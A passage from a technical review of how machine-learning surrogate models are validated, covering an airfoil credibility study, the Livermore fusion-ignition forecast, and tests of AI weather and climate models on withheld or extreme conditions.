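With measurements of the real system, an analyst can work out how much of a surrogate's error comes from the surrogate itself and how much from the simulation it approximates. *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil* (Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, 2024) does this for a well-known wing cross-section. Its neural network had only two inputs, so it doesn't show what the best surrogates can do. The paper is useful because it works through a complete assessment using the formulas in ASME's VVUQ 20 standard.

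### The VVUQ 20 calculation

At one validation point, let *S* be the model's prediction and *D* the measurement. The comparison error is

*E* = *S* − *D*

The standard weighs this error against a validation uncertainty:

*U*val = √(*U*num² + *U*input² + *U*D²)

Here *U*num is the numerical uncertainty, *U*input the input uncertainty and *U*D the measurement uncertainty, each at the 95 percent level. The error from the model's own physics, roughly the model discrepancy, should then lie between *E* − *U*val and *E* + *U*val. To assess a surrogate, Kirsch and colleagues let *S* be the surrogate's prediction and added a fourth term, *U*surr², under the square root.

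Suppose a surrogate predicts a drag coefficient of 0.0095 and a wind tunnel test gives 0.0085, so *E* is 0.0010. The numerical uncertainty is 0.0004, the measurement uncertainty is 0.0002, the surrogate term is 0.0003 and the input uncertainty is zero. Then *U*val is about 0.0005, and the model's error lies between about 0.0005 and 0.0015. This range excludes zero, so the prediction is too high for some reason other than a noisy measurement or a coarse mesh.

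A range that includes zero doesn't show that the surrogate is accurate. If the measurement uncertainty were 0.0020, the range would include zero only because the measurement was too imprecise to reveal the error. An engineer with an acceptance criterion should therefore compare it with the ends of the range. If the design can tolerate an error of 0.0010, the surrogate in the example doesn't qualify, because its error could be 0.0015.

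### What the airfoil study found

The NACA 0012 is a symmetric wing section, and NASA publishes a test case based on it for checking turbulence models. Kirsch and colleagues simulated the airflow with a method that represents turbulence by an approximate formula. They used Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million and angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) from −10 to 10 degrees. Their network learned to predict the lift and drag coefficients from the Reynolds number and the angle of attack. Each random test set had five points, a tenth of the data, so the dataset came from at most about fifty simulated conditions.

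The team estimated the numerical error by comparing meshes of 240,000, 960,000 and 3.84 million cells. They used the calculation described earlier for a second-order code, then multiplied the result by a safety factor of 1.25 if the error shrinks at close to the expected rate, or 3 if it doesn't. A remaining error of 0.1 would become an uncertainty of 0.125 or 0.3.

The surrogate did extremely well on the usual machine learning test. The team split the data into ten parts, trained the network ten times with a different part left out each time, and repeated the whole process three times. The typical error on the omitted points was 0.0006 for the lift coefficient and 0.0002 for the drag coefficient. At a lift coefficient of 0.5, the lift error is about 0.1 percent.

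The errors relative to the wind tunnel were much larger. They were below 20 percent over most of the range but higher for lift near zero degrees, where a symmetric wing produces almost no lift and even a small error is large in relative terms. The surrogate's error closely followed the simulation's error across angles, so Kirsch and colleagues attribute most of it to the simulation. More training data from the same simulation would hardly have reduced it. At some angles the surrogate was closer to the measurements than the simulation was, because it happened to deviate from the simulation in the right direction.

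The surrogate term is the weakest part of the calculation. The team trained and tested the network 100 times, which gave between three and seven predictions at each angle, and took the largest prediction minus the mean as *U*surr. Like the spread of an ensemble, this misses any error that all the runs share. It also depends on the number of predictions. If the predictions are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the largest of three exceeds the mean by 0.85*σ* on average, and the largest of seven by 1.35*σ*. Both are well below the 1.96*σ* needed for a 95 percent uncertainty. The team could have measured the difference between the surrogate and the simulation directly, because it had the simulation result at every held-out point.

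The total uncertainty did not cover much of the wind-tunnel data. Under VVUQ 20, this indicates real error in the model, and Kirsch and colleagues suggest correcting the surrogate for it. But they left out input uncertainty for lack of time and resources, and they based the measurement uncertainty on a remark in a 1988 NASA report that repeating a test near zero degrees changed the drag coefficient by no more than 0.0002. Some of what looks like model error may therefore be uncertainty that the calculation missed.

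Repeating a test also can't reveal an error that both runs share. The NASA researchers had attached grit to the wing to make the airflow turbulent. In slides on the airfoil study, Kirsch and colleagues compare measurements made with three kinds of grit. Two sets agree very well, but the third, with a "wrap-around" arrangement, differs significantly. According to the NASA report, that arrangement cuts the maximum ratio of lift to drag by 20 to 30 percent. An analyst who validated the same surrogate against the wrap-around measurements would have reached a different verdict.

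The team also had wind-tunnel data for a Reynolds number of 4 million, at which it had run no simulations. The surrogate did about as well there as at the Reynolds numbers in its training data. This is encouraging, but the surrogate only had to interpolate between 2 and 6 million, and the effect of Reynolds number is smooth.

Angle of attack is harder. The team stopped at 10 degrees because at higher angles the air starts to separate from the wing and lift no longer rises linearly. Near 15 degrees, some of the simulations failed to converge. The study therefore excludes stall, which matters a great deal in wing design. The measurements went down only to −4 degrees, so the predictions between −10 and −4 could not be compared with data. Symmetry can fill that gap, because a symmetric wing at −8 degrees should have the same drag as at 8 degrees and the opposite lift, but there is no similar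 argument for angles above 10 degrees.

Kirsch and colleagues left predictions outside the training regime for later work. Their follow-up, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, adds the Mach number as a third input and covers a much wider range of conditions. It compares how the surrogate performs near the edges of the training data and further inside. It also fits a formula to the known validation errors and tests it on points held out of the training data. Such a formula may work well between tested conditions, but beyond them it has the same problem as the discrepancy term in O'Hagan's simple machine example, which had no data from which to learn the error at high effort.

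### Predicting the failure of a storage tank

Engineers can measure a wing's lift quickly, but measuring a small probability of failure would require testing a great many tanks. Sandia designed a validation challenge around this problem, and the resulting papers were published in 2016. Several teams received the same data and computer model of a storage tank and had to predict failure under untested conditions.

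*ASME V&V challenge problem* describes how one Sandia team calibrated the model, validated it, worked out which inputs mattered most and then predicted the tank's reliability. The team used Gaussian process and polynomial surrogates for the calibration and the uncertainty analysis, and then rated the evidence with Sandia's maturity model.

Failure probabilities are very sensitive to small errors in the predicted stress. Suppose a model predicts that the stress in a tank's wall varies normally with a standard deviation of 5 percent of its mean, and the wall fails at a stress three standard deviations above that mean. The predicted probability of failure is about 1 in 740. If the true mean is half a standard deviation higher than predicted, an error of only 2.5 percent, the probability is about 1 in 160, nearly five times as high. If the model has the right mean but the true spread is a quarter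 larger than predicted, the probability is about six times as high. A surrogate like Propp and colleagues' first glacier model, which gave the right average but too narrow a spread, would be dangerous here because it would underestimate the probability of failure.

A 2.5 percent error could easily pass a validation test designed for stresses, so a team that predicts failure needs a much stricter acceptance criterion.

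Giving several teams the same problem can show how much the answer depends on the analysts. They choose which data to use for calibration, which to keep for validation and what to assume about the model's errors, and each choice can change the result. If the teams disagree widely, at least some of their error bars are too narrow. Agreement is weaker evidence, because they all started from the same model and could share its mistakes. To score the answers, the organisers would need to know the true probability of failure, which is possible if they generate the data themselves from a known system.

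### How Livermore forecast a fusion shot

At the National Ignition Facility, part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel about a millimetre across. A shot achieves ignition if the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered. A shot in August 2021 came fairly close, releasing 1.35 megajoules from a 1.9-megajoule laser pulse. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility's laser fusion milestone ignites debate* reported that several attempts to repeat it fell short.

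Researchers could not tell from simulations whether a new design would do better. Simulations have been essential to designing these experiments but are "not yet truly predictive", according to *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (2025). For example, fusion consistently peaks 400 to 700 picoseconds later than the simulations predict, and analysts adjust empirical settings for each type of experiment to match the data. Humbird, Gaffney and Kur add in *Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments* that analysts can often explain a shot afterwards by tuning a simulation's inputs to match what happened, but to forecast a shot they need to know beforehand what is likely to go wrong.

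The laboratory's Cognitive Simulation group learned this from earlier shots. Kruse, Kur and colleagues, in *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*, and Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, describe the method:

1. Simulate the August 2021 capsule about 30,000 times while varying eight inputs. These describe flaws that are hard to observe, such as uneven X-rays, bad timing and capsule material mixing into the fuel.
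2. Train a neural network to predict, from the eight inputs, what the instruments would record, including the number of neutrons, the temperature and the shape of the hot fuel.
3. For each past shot, find the inputs that reproduce the measurements. This Bayesian calibration takes about a million evaluations, far too many for the simulation itself.
4. Combine the results for the August shot and its repeats into one probability distribution, which describes how the flaws vary from shot to shot.
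5. Run a few dozen simulations of the new design and use them to retrain the network. This step, called transfer learning, takes far fewer runs than training a new network.
6. Draw flaws from the distribution and feed them through the retrained network. The share of predicted yields above the laser energy is the probability of ignition.

The team expressed the variation in yield among earlier shots as physical flaws, so it could estimate how the same flaws would affect a design with a thicker capsule and a stronger laser pulse. This follows the advice of Oliver and colleagues to put the uncertainty inside the model. Fitting a bell curve to the earlier yields would have been simpler, but the curve would have applied only to the old design.

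The forecast still rests on assumptions that the data could not test. The team adjusted the distribution of flaws slightly for the new design, but otherwise assumed that the flaws would vary as before. It also had few shots to learn from; Kustowski and colleagues' slides list four. A normal distribution over eight inputs has eight means and 36 variances and covariances, so with four shots, much of it has to come from the simulations and expert judgement. As in O'Hagan's example, the calibrated inputs may also compensate for errors in the simulation, for instance by adding extra mixing, and the same amount may not be right for a different capsule.

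FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reports that the designers relied on traditional methods and used machine learning only to predict the result. The forecast was therefore not inflated by a search for the highest prediction, a problem discussed in the previous section.

### Which forecast came before the shot

On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, the first ignition in a laboratory. Published accounts differ on the probability the model had assigned to ignition. The abstract of *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives a probability above 70 percent and describes the prediction as made before the experiment. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives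 74 percent.

The accounts closest to the event give about 50 percent. Eight days after the shot, the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, told reporters that the previous week's predictions had indicated "a better than 50% chance", which is also consistent with 74 percent. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* is more specific. It reports that the team finished its analysis in late November, arrived at "just a shade over 50%" and showed the result to senior managers a few days before the shot. Kruse and colleagues also give approximately 50 percent, as does an Imperial College London notice for a talk on the experiment, which dates the prediction to a week before the shot.

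Gizmodo's article also contains the likely explanation. Paraphrasing the study's co-author Kelli Humbird, it reports that later changes to the model's physics raised its predictions from 50 to 70 percent. The article calls this an increase in accuracy, but the figures match the two published probabilities of ignition. So the forecast issued before the shot was almost certainly about 50 percent, and the 70 percent figure came from a model that the team revised after learning the result.

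The revision may well have improved the model, but the December shot is no longer an independent test of it. Even if researchers never fit the model to that shot, knowing that it succeeded may lead them to look harder for missing physics that would raise the predicted probability of success than for physics that would lower it.

The figure for the older design has also changed. The laboratory's article gives the August 2021 design a 17.3 percent chance of ignition and the December design 50.2 percent, while Kustowski and colleagues' slides from November 2023 give 7 and 48 percent. The predicted improvement is therefore about threefold in the article and about sevenfold in the slides.

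### How much one success shows

If we ignore when each forecast was made, the successful ignition favours the 74 percent forecast over the 50 percent one by a factor of only about 1.5 (0.74/0.50 = 1.48). Someone who considered the two equally plausible beforehand should now give the 74 percent forecast a 60 percent chance of being the better one. If 74 percent is the true probability, it would take about 25 shots of an unchanged design, on average, to favour it over 50 percent by a factor of 20. Kustowski and colleagues put the number of full-scale shots at roughly ten a year.

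The success is stronger evidence against the old odds, because it was about seven times as likely under a 50 percent forecast as under a 7 percent one. This supports the view that the December design was better than its predecessor, as the designers already believed on other grounds.

A forecast of 50 percent is especially hard to fault, because it is equally compatible with ignition and failure. The group's yield forecast was easier to get wrong. It projected two to three times the 2021 record, or about 2.7 to 4 megajoules, and the shot produced 3.15. Since the model also gave about even odds of a yield below 2.05 megajoules, its distribution was probably lopsided, with good shots clustered around three megajoules and a long tail of disappointing ones. The laboratory's Brian Spears recalled that the result was towards the upper end of the region that held half the probability. This is a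 respectable result, though any sufficiently wide forecast would also have included 3.15.

Selection effects also make published case studies a poor basis for estimating how often such forecasts are right. A forecast of 10 percent before a success, or of 90 percent before a failure, might never have become a paper in *Science*. Case studies are better for showing that a method is feasible and for exposing its weak points, as the airfoil study did with the surrogate term. The fusion team showed that it could produce a forecast with error bars in time for a scheduled shot, using dozens of new simulations instead of 30,000. Humbird said shortly afterwards that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model", and that the group hoped to repeat the exercise on the next several experiments.

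### Later shots

Power Technology's *US scientists achieve repeated nuclear fusion ignition for the first time* later reported ignition in four of the facility's last six attempts. If all six had the same chance of success, that result would be 1.3 times as likely at 74 percent as at 50 percent, which is even weaker evidence for the higher figure than the single success was. The comparison is rough because the shots were not identical.

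Kustowski and colleagues compared the forecast for the December design with later shots at the same laser energy and wrote that these shots "validated the predictions". Their slides mark the region that should contain half of the outcomes, so if the forecast is good, about half of the shots should fall outside it. With only a handful of shots, it is hard to tell whether the region holds 50 percent of outcomes or 70.

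The results do vary as much as the model's predictions suggest. In April 2025, a retest of a design that had earlier released 5 megajoules released a record 8.6, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026). The laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery, the kind of variation that the group's method is supposed to capture.

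Humbird and colleagues have also used the model to extrapolate from 1.9-megajoule shots to 2.2-megajoule ones, a larger step than the one in December 2022. The 2023 slides contain forecasts for three designs that the facility had not yet tested, all with a 2.05-megajoule laser.

| Design | Chance of more than 1 megajoule | Chance of ignition | Middle half of predicted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 83% | 2.8 to 7.3 megajoules |
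| B | 96% | 93% | 6.0 to 9.9 megajoules |
| C | 88% | 74% | 1.9 to 8.6 megajoules |

These forecasts are bolder than the one for December 2022 and easier to refute. If design B failed to ignite in at least two of its first three shots, that would be strong evidence against the forecast. A design with a 93 percent chance of ignition would do that badly only about once in 70 times, compared with half the time for a design with a 50 percent chance.

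## Experiments that withhold a regime from training

Researchers can test how a surrogate handles unfamiliar conditions without waiting for new experiments. They remove a class of conditions from the training data, retrain the model, and compare its predictions for those conditions with the data they removed.

The experiment needs a second model that was trained on the withheld regime. Suppose a model trained only on winters has an error of 1 in winter and 3 in summer. If a model trained on both seasons has a summer error of 2.5, then 1.5 of the 2-point increase arises because summers are harder to predict, and only 0.5 comes from the missing data.

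### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually well-controlled experiment of this kind. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and then takes its own prediction as the next input. They trained it on reanalysis data from 1979 to 2015.

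Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the team removed every sample in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This roughly excludes storms of Category 3 and above on the five-category scale. They also removed the two samples before each of these, because part of the training has the network predict two steps ahead, and the strong storms would otherwise have remained as the correct answers for those predictions. This took out a quarter of the data. The team also built three other reduced training sets for comparison.

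| Training set | What the team removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Strengthen fairly well, but somewhat too little |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, none with a strong cyclone | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong cyclones | Samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Barely fall below 980 hPa |
| None in the western Pacific | The same, but only for that basin | Storms there strengthen, but less than with the full data |
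| None in the North Atlantic | The same, but only for that basin | Storms there strengthen, but less than with the full data |

They trained five networks on each set from different random starting points. Each of the 25 networks took about a week on four graphics processors, so the experiment would have taken one graphics processor nearly two years.

The test cases were 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, the team's definition of Category 5 in reanalysis data. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023. Almost all forecasts from networks trained on the full or random sets predicted that Lee's pressure would drop below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly regaining strength, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days.

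The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began a day before the storm passed 988 hPa, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day and then nearly stopped strengthening. If the forecast began a day after, the predicted storm weakened back towards the intensities in the training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

The usual scores did not reveal this failure. The networks trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, cyclone tracks and the intensity of Category 1 and 2 storms. A forecaster using one of them would have had no reason to doubt its prediction of a moderate storm.

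The training data included low pressures, because the team had left in winter storms from outside the tropics, which reach pressures similar to those of tropical cyclones. These examples did not help the networks with tropical cyclones. The winter storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and the two kinds of storm have different relationships between pressure and wind.

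Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The networks that had seen none in the western Pacific still predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of the storms there, and matched the fully trained networks on 3 of the 13. This surprised the team, because the inputs implicitly reveal location and a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. The Atlantic result is weaker evidence, because at most seven of the 20 test storms were outside the western Pacific and withholding the strong Atlantic storms removed only about 9 percent of the strong storms from training.

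Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed gradient-wind balance, a relationship between pressure and wind that holds in real cyclones. The forecasts violated it near the storm's centre, and those from the fully trained networks did so about as badly as those from networks trained with storms withheld. This check would therefore not have distinguished the networks that could forecast Category 5 storms from those that couldn't. The result also suggests that enforcing the balance would not have made up for the missing storms.

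Sun and colleagues ran thousands of forecasts, but of only 20 storms and with one fairly old model. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they call this speculation. Newer models forecast real cyclones well in several respects, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), but they were trained on records that contain strong cyclones. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) suggests retraining models without the extremes, as Sun and colleagues did, to find out how much a forecast of record heat depends on similar events in the training data.

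### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

A model that can transfer what it learns from one ocean to another may be able to forecast a local record without extrapolating. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, using the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall averaged 60 millimetres in 12 hours over a box 100 kilometres wide, while the highest value for that box in the training data was 33 millimetres. Yet two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

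The paper distinguishes two ways a model could have predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai. It could have extrapolated from weaker storms nearby, or it could have applied what it learned from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere, which the paper calls translocation. The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north.

To test this, the team trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped rainfall from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres in 12 hours and left Dubai's own records unchanged. The rainfall forecast for Dubai then dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres, while the predicted winds and pressures remained correct and global accuracy hardly changed.

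This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecasts for Dubai depend on what it learned elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the altered data contained powerful storms with falsely low rainfall. A model that could extrapolate from accurate records might still learn from these that rainfall never exceeds 30 millimetres. A cleaner test would have trained GraphCast from scratch without the strong storms, but the team considered that too expensive.

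GraphCast also did poorly on extremes that were within its training data. For the five heaviest comparable rainstorms of 2020 to 2023, which produced 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres, even though the training data included a similar storm with 126 millimetres. The paper attributes part of the shortfall to smoothing. If a model predicts intense rain slightly to one side of where it falls, the usual training objective penalises it twice, for the rain it missed and for the rain it wrongly predicted, so a blurred forecast scores better. A third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 one day ahead, although its training data were the same for both. Without a comparison model, researchers could easily mistake this kind of error for a failure to extrapolate.

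### A generator that produced withheld storms

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its model, StormGen, produces hourly rainfall maps for southeast Texas. Given the first hours of a real storm and desired properties such as duration and peak rainfall, StormGen generates many possible continuations. It is meant for engineers who need more examples of severe storms than a ten-year record contains.

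The team removed the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34.4 percent of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak rainfall. This share did not fall systematically for the more severe storms.

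The experiment differs from the cyclone study in three respects:

- **Task.** FourCastNet had to predict what a particular storm would do. StormGen had to include something like the real storm among its 32 attempts.
- **Conditioning.** FourCastNet received only the state of the atmosphere. StormGen also received an instruction to produce an extreme storm, although not the duration or peak of the storm in question. Much of the difficulty in forecasting Hurricane Lee was predicting that it would become extreme.
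- **Definition of "unseen".** The cyclone study removed all tropical pressures below a threshold. StormGen's boundary applied to combinations, so a withheld storm could resemble one retained storm in duration and another in peak rainfall.

The 34.4 percent figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose a generator ignored the first hours of the storm and spread its output evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a twofold range of durations and a twofold range of peaks. For a storm in the middle of both ranges, 2 ln 1.25/ln 2, or 64 percent, of its output would match on any one property, and 41 percent would match on both. If each range were 2.5-fold, 24 percent would match on both. So the result shows that StormGen can produce storms beyond its training boundary, but not how much the early rainfall helped it produce the right one.

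Tsao and colleagues gave StormGen a single hour of rainfall from Hurricane Harvey. The median of its 64 continuations was 268 millimetres over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours, compared with 168 in the reference data. The reference total was within the range of the continuations, but the model tends to make storms too long and too wet. Tsao and colleagues say the frequency and size of the generated storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities.

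The withheld-storm result may well be right, but it needs replication, because other parts of the paper give reason for caution. The supplement describes the main model in detail but not the retraining without extreme storms. A test of flood coverage uses altered historical storms instead of StormGen's output, and the improvement is reported as from 60 to 76 percent in the introduction but from 72 to 97 percent in the results. A figure comparing StormGen with a rival model uses constructed examples.

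A model can also be made to produce an extreme storm without anyone knowing how likely that storm is. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the weather two days before a stage of Hurricane Fiona until a model turned it into a storm more intense than Hurricane Sandy. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced a storm close to that intensity. Hakim and Agrawal state that the method gives no probabilities.

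Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used a simple climate simulator as the truth, which let them check probabilities. They trained a surrogate on 100 simulated years, then compared its heat waves with an ensemble of 50,000 simulated summers. The surrogate got the frequency of heat waves wrong even for events expected about once a decade, which a century of data should contain several times. But it was good at judging which simulations were heading towards a heat wave. When the team used it only to make that judgement and left the weather to the simulator, 400 parallel simulations gave accurate frequencies for events as rare as once in 50,000 years. As with the multifidelity methods described earlier, the surrogate's errors mainly affected how efficient the calculation was.

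### AI climate models with warmer seas

A climate model's main purpose is to predict conditions that have not occurred yet. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models trained on reanalysis data for 1979 to 2014. Each takes sea surface temperature as an input and simulates the atmosphere above it. Most had smaller errors on the historical climate than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physics-based model. This is unsurprising because they had trained on the data used to score them.

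The groups then ran the models with every sea surface 2 degrees warmer, and again with 4 degrees. In physics-based models, the air over the sea warms by about as much as the water, and the land warms more. The AI models NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM came fairly close to this. Two versions of ArchesWeather produced warming, but not the extra warming over land. The other models, ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, warmed too little over the sea and implausibly cooled over land.

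NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations of large-scale atmospheric motion and uses a neural network for the rest, so its success fits the argument for hybrids in earlier sections. DLESyM does not solve these equations, but its input has sea temperatures filled in over the continents. The experiment raised those values too, which may partly explain why its land warmed. Several of the models that did badly fill the land with a constant, which the experiment did not change. Henn and colleagues found that the treatment of land does not fully explain the differences, since ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM handle it in broadly similar ways but responded very differently.

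Nobody has observations of a world with seas 4 degrees warmer, so these tests compare one model with another. Disagreement can still be informative, because a model that predicts cooler land when all the oceans warm is almost certainly wrong.

Models can also match past warming for the wrong reason. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, examined ACE2-ERA5, which is related to one of the eight models and also takes carbon dioxide as an input. It reproduced the historical warming over land, but that warming disappeared when they held carbon dioxide constant and let the seas warm as observed. In a similar experiment, physics-based models still produced about two thirds of their land warming (0.60 of 0.90 degrees over 34 years), because warmer seas heat the land. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together throughout the training period,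 so ACE2-ERA5 could not learn their separate effects from the data, and its land warming came almost entirely from the carbon dioxide input.

Baxter and colleagues found that cBottle-1.3 reproduced a regular reversal of winds in the tropical stratosphere, but only in the years it was trained on. This suggests that it had learned when the reversals happened, not what causes them. In a test on the training years alone, it would have been the best of the models compared at reproducing the reversals.

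### What predicts success

The cyclone and Dubai studies suggest that a model can handle an unseen case when the same physical process appears elsewhere in its training data at similar strength. If so, whether a case is outside the training regime depends more on the process than on the place or the value of any one variable. Training on strong Pacific cyclones helped the model predict Atlantic ones, but training on deep winter storms did not help it predict cyclones, despite their similar pressures.

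The account also fits some results from outside weather. The networks that Kurniawan and colleagues trained on carbon calculate a crystal's energy from the surroundings of each atom, so a new structure can be easy to predict if its atoms have familiar neighbours at familiar distances. Strong compression changes those distances for every atom at once, and the errors grew under compression and stretching. The error of He and colleagues' glacier surrogate, a neural operator, rose only gradually after the century it had trained on, as expected if the ice behaves much the same in year 101 as in year 100. Neither group retrained its model with the unfamiliar cases included, so the results don't separate the effect of missing data from the difficulty of the task.

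Distance from the training data matters as well, but researchers have to choose how to measure it. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, use the energy distance:

*D* = 2E‖*X* − *Y*‖ − E‖*X* − *X*′‖ − E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖

Here *X* and *X*′ are random draws from the old conditions, *Y* and *Y*′ are random draws from the new ones, and E denotes an average. If the old values are 0 or 1 with equal probability and the new ones are 2 or 3, the average gap between old and new is 2 and the average gap within each group is 0.5, so *D* = 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3. If the distributions are identical, *D* is zero. By this and similar measures, the evidence that the atmosphere differs from that of 1979 to 1988 grows stronger with each later period. The measure covers only the variables put into it, so based on pressure alone, it would place a deep winter storm close to a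 strong cyclone.

Surrogates seem able to handle conditions modestly different from those they were trained on. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) describes a test of an ocean surrogate on a simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago, when the pattern of surface heating was different but few values were far outside the modern range. The surrogate reproduced large-scale patterns, seasonal changes and variability, but was less successful with interactions deep in the ocean.

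Accuracy on data from the training regime is a poor guide to performance in a withheld one. In the ocean study, later training checkpoints of the surrogate had lower squared errors on data from the training regime but did not always do better on the ancient climate. In the turbulence comparison by Grogan and colleagues, the Gaussian process lost its large advantage outside the training regime.

Performance on one unfamiliar regime may be a better guide to performance on another. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained 200 variants of a small network to predict monthly rainfall from temperature, pressure patterns and moisture. They trained each variant on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one. Separately, they trained each variant on data from 1979 to 1988 and tested it on data from 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, the variants that performed better after the change of season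 also performed better after the change of climate. The seasonal test requires no new data, so developers could use it routinely. But it only ranks models, so even the top-ranked one could have an unacceptable error.

The evidence for building physics into a model is encouraging but mixed. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that splitting a model into physically meaningful parts substantially reduced its errors on unfamiliar conditions but made it modestly less accurate on familiar ones. As in the work of Oliver and colleagues, the idea is that a new situation may consist of familiar parts in a new combination. NeuralGCM's response to warmer seas also suggests that built-in physics helps, but the eight AIMIP models differ in too many respects for the comparison to isolate the effect of NeuralGCM's equations.

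If a trusted simulation can supply the missing data, adding them to the training set is a more direct remedy. Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to generate cyclones stronger than any on record and including them in training. The network would then depend on the simulation being accurate for storms that nobody has observed.

### What the choice of regime leaves open

A withheld-regime experiment tests a training method rather than the model people will use, which normally trains on all the data. No forecaster would use the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones, but their failure is relevant because the full model may face a similar problem with a storm stronger than any on record. However, the step from Category 2 to Category 5 may be larger or smaller than the step from the strongest recorded storm to the next record, and the experiment does not show how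 the two compare.

The result also depends on how the experimenter defines the regime. Dubai's rainfall was unprecedented in Dubai but unremarkable for the northern hemisphere. Someone who withheld only the Dubai records would probably have concluded that GraphCast extrapolates well, but might have concluded the opposite after withholding every comparable storm. Developers who want a favourable result can choose, perhaps unintentionally, a regime that resembles the remaining training data.

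Researchers can withhold only conditions for which they already have data, so they cannot draw a random sample of the regimes a model will meet. If they could, a model that passed tests on 20 randomly drawn regimes would have a failure rate across regimes below about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Running more experiments on withheld regimes does not provide a similar bound, because the available conditions tend to involve known processes, and a future climate or an untested material may involve a process that no record contains.

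## Evidence from operational weather forecasting

Weather forecasters can learn within days whether a prediction was right, unlike almost everyone else who relies on a surrogate. They issue each forecast before the event, observe what happens, and can compare the forecast's error with that of a physics-based model started from the same day's weather.

Every six hours during a storm, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predict its position and maximum wind at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season they compare the predictions for every storm with the "best track", a careful reconstruction of its path and strength. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) records 240 forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 and 298 for the eastern Pacific. The center's *Forecast Verification* website lists the errors of individual forecasts back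 to 1970.

The center compares models only on occasions when all of them were available, so a model can't gain by missing a difficult storm. It also measures each error *e* against the error *e*₀ of a simple formula that uses past storms and the current storm's motion, but no other information about the atmosphere:

skill = 100 × (*e*₀ − *e*)/*e*₀

If the baseline formula misses by 200 nautical miles and a model misses by 60, the model's error is 70 percent smaller, so its skill is 70 percent. Both errors fall in a season of easy storms, so the skill score depends less on the season's difficulty than the model's raw error does.

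### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Good average scores are weak evidence that a model forecasts rare weather well. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) therefore tested AI models only on record-breaking values. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017, roughly the period on which the models had been trained. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells.

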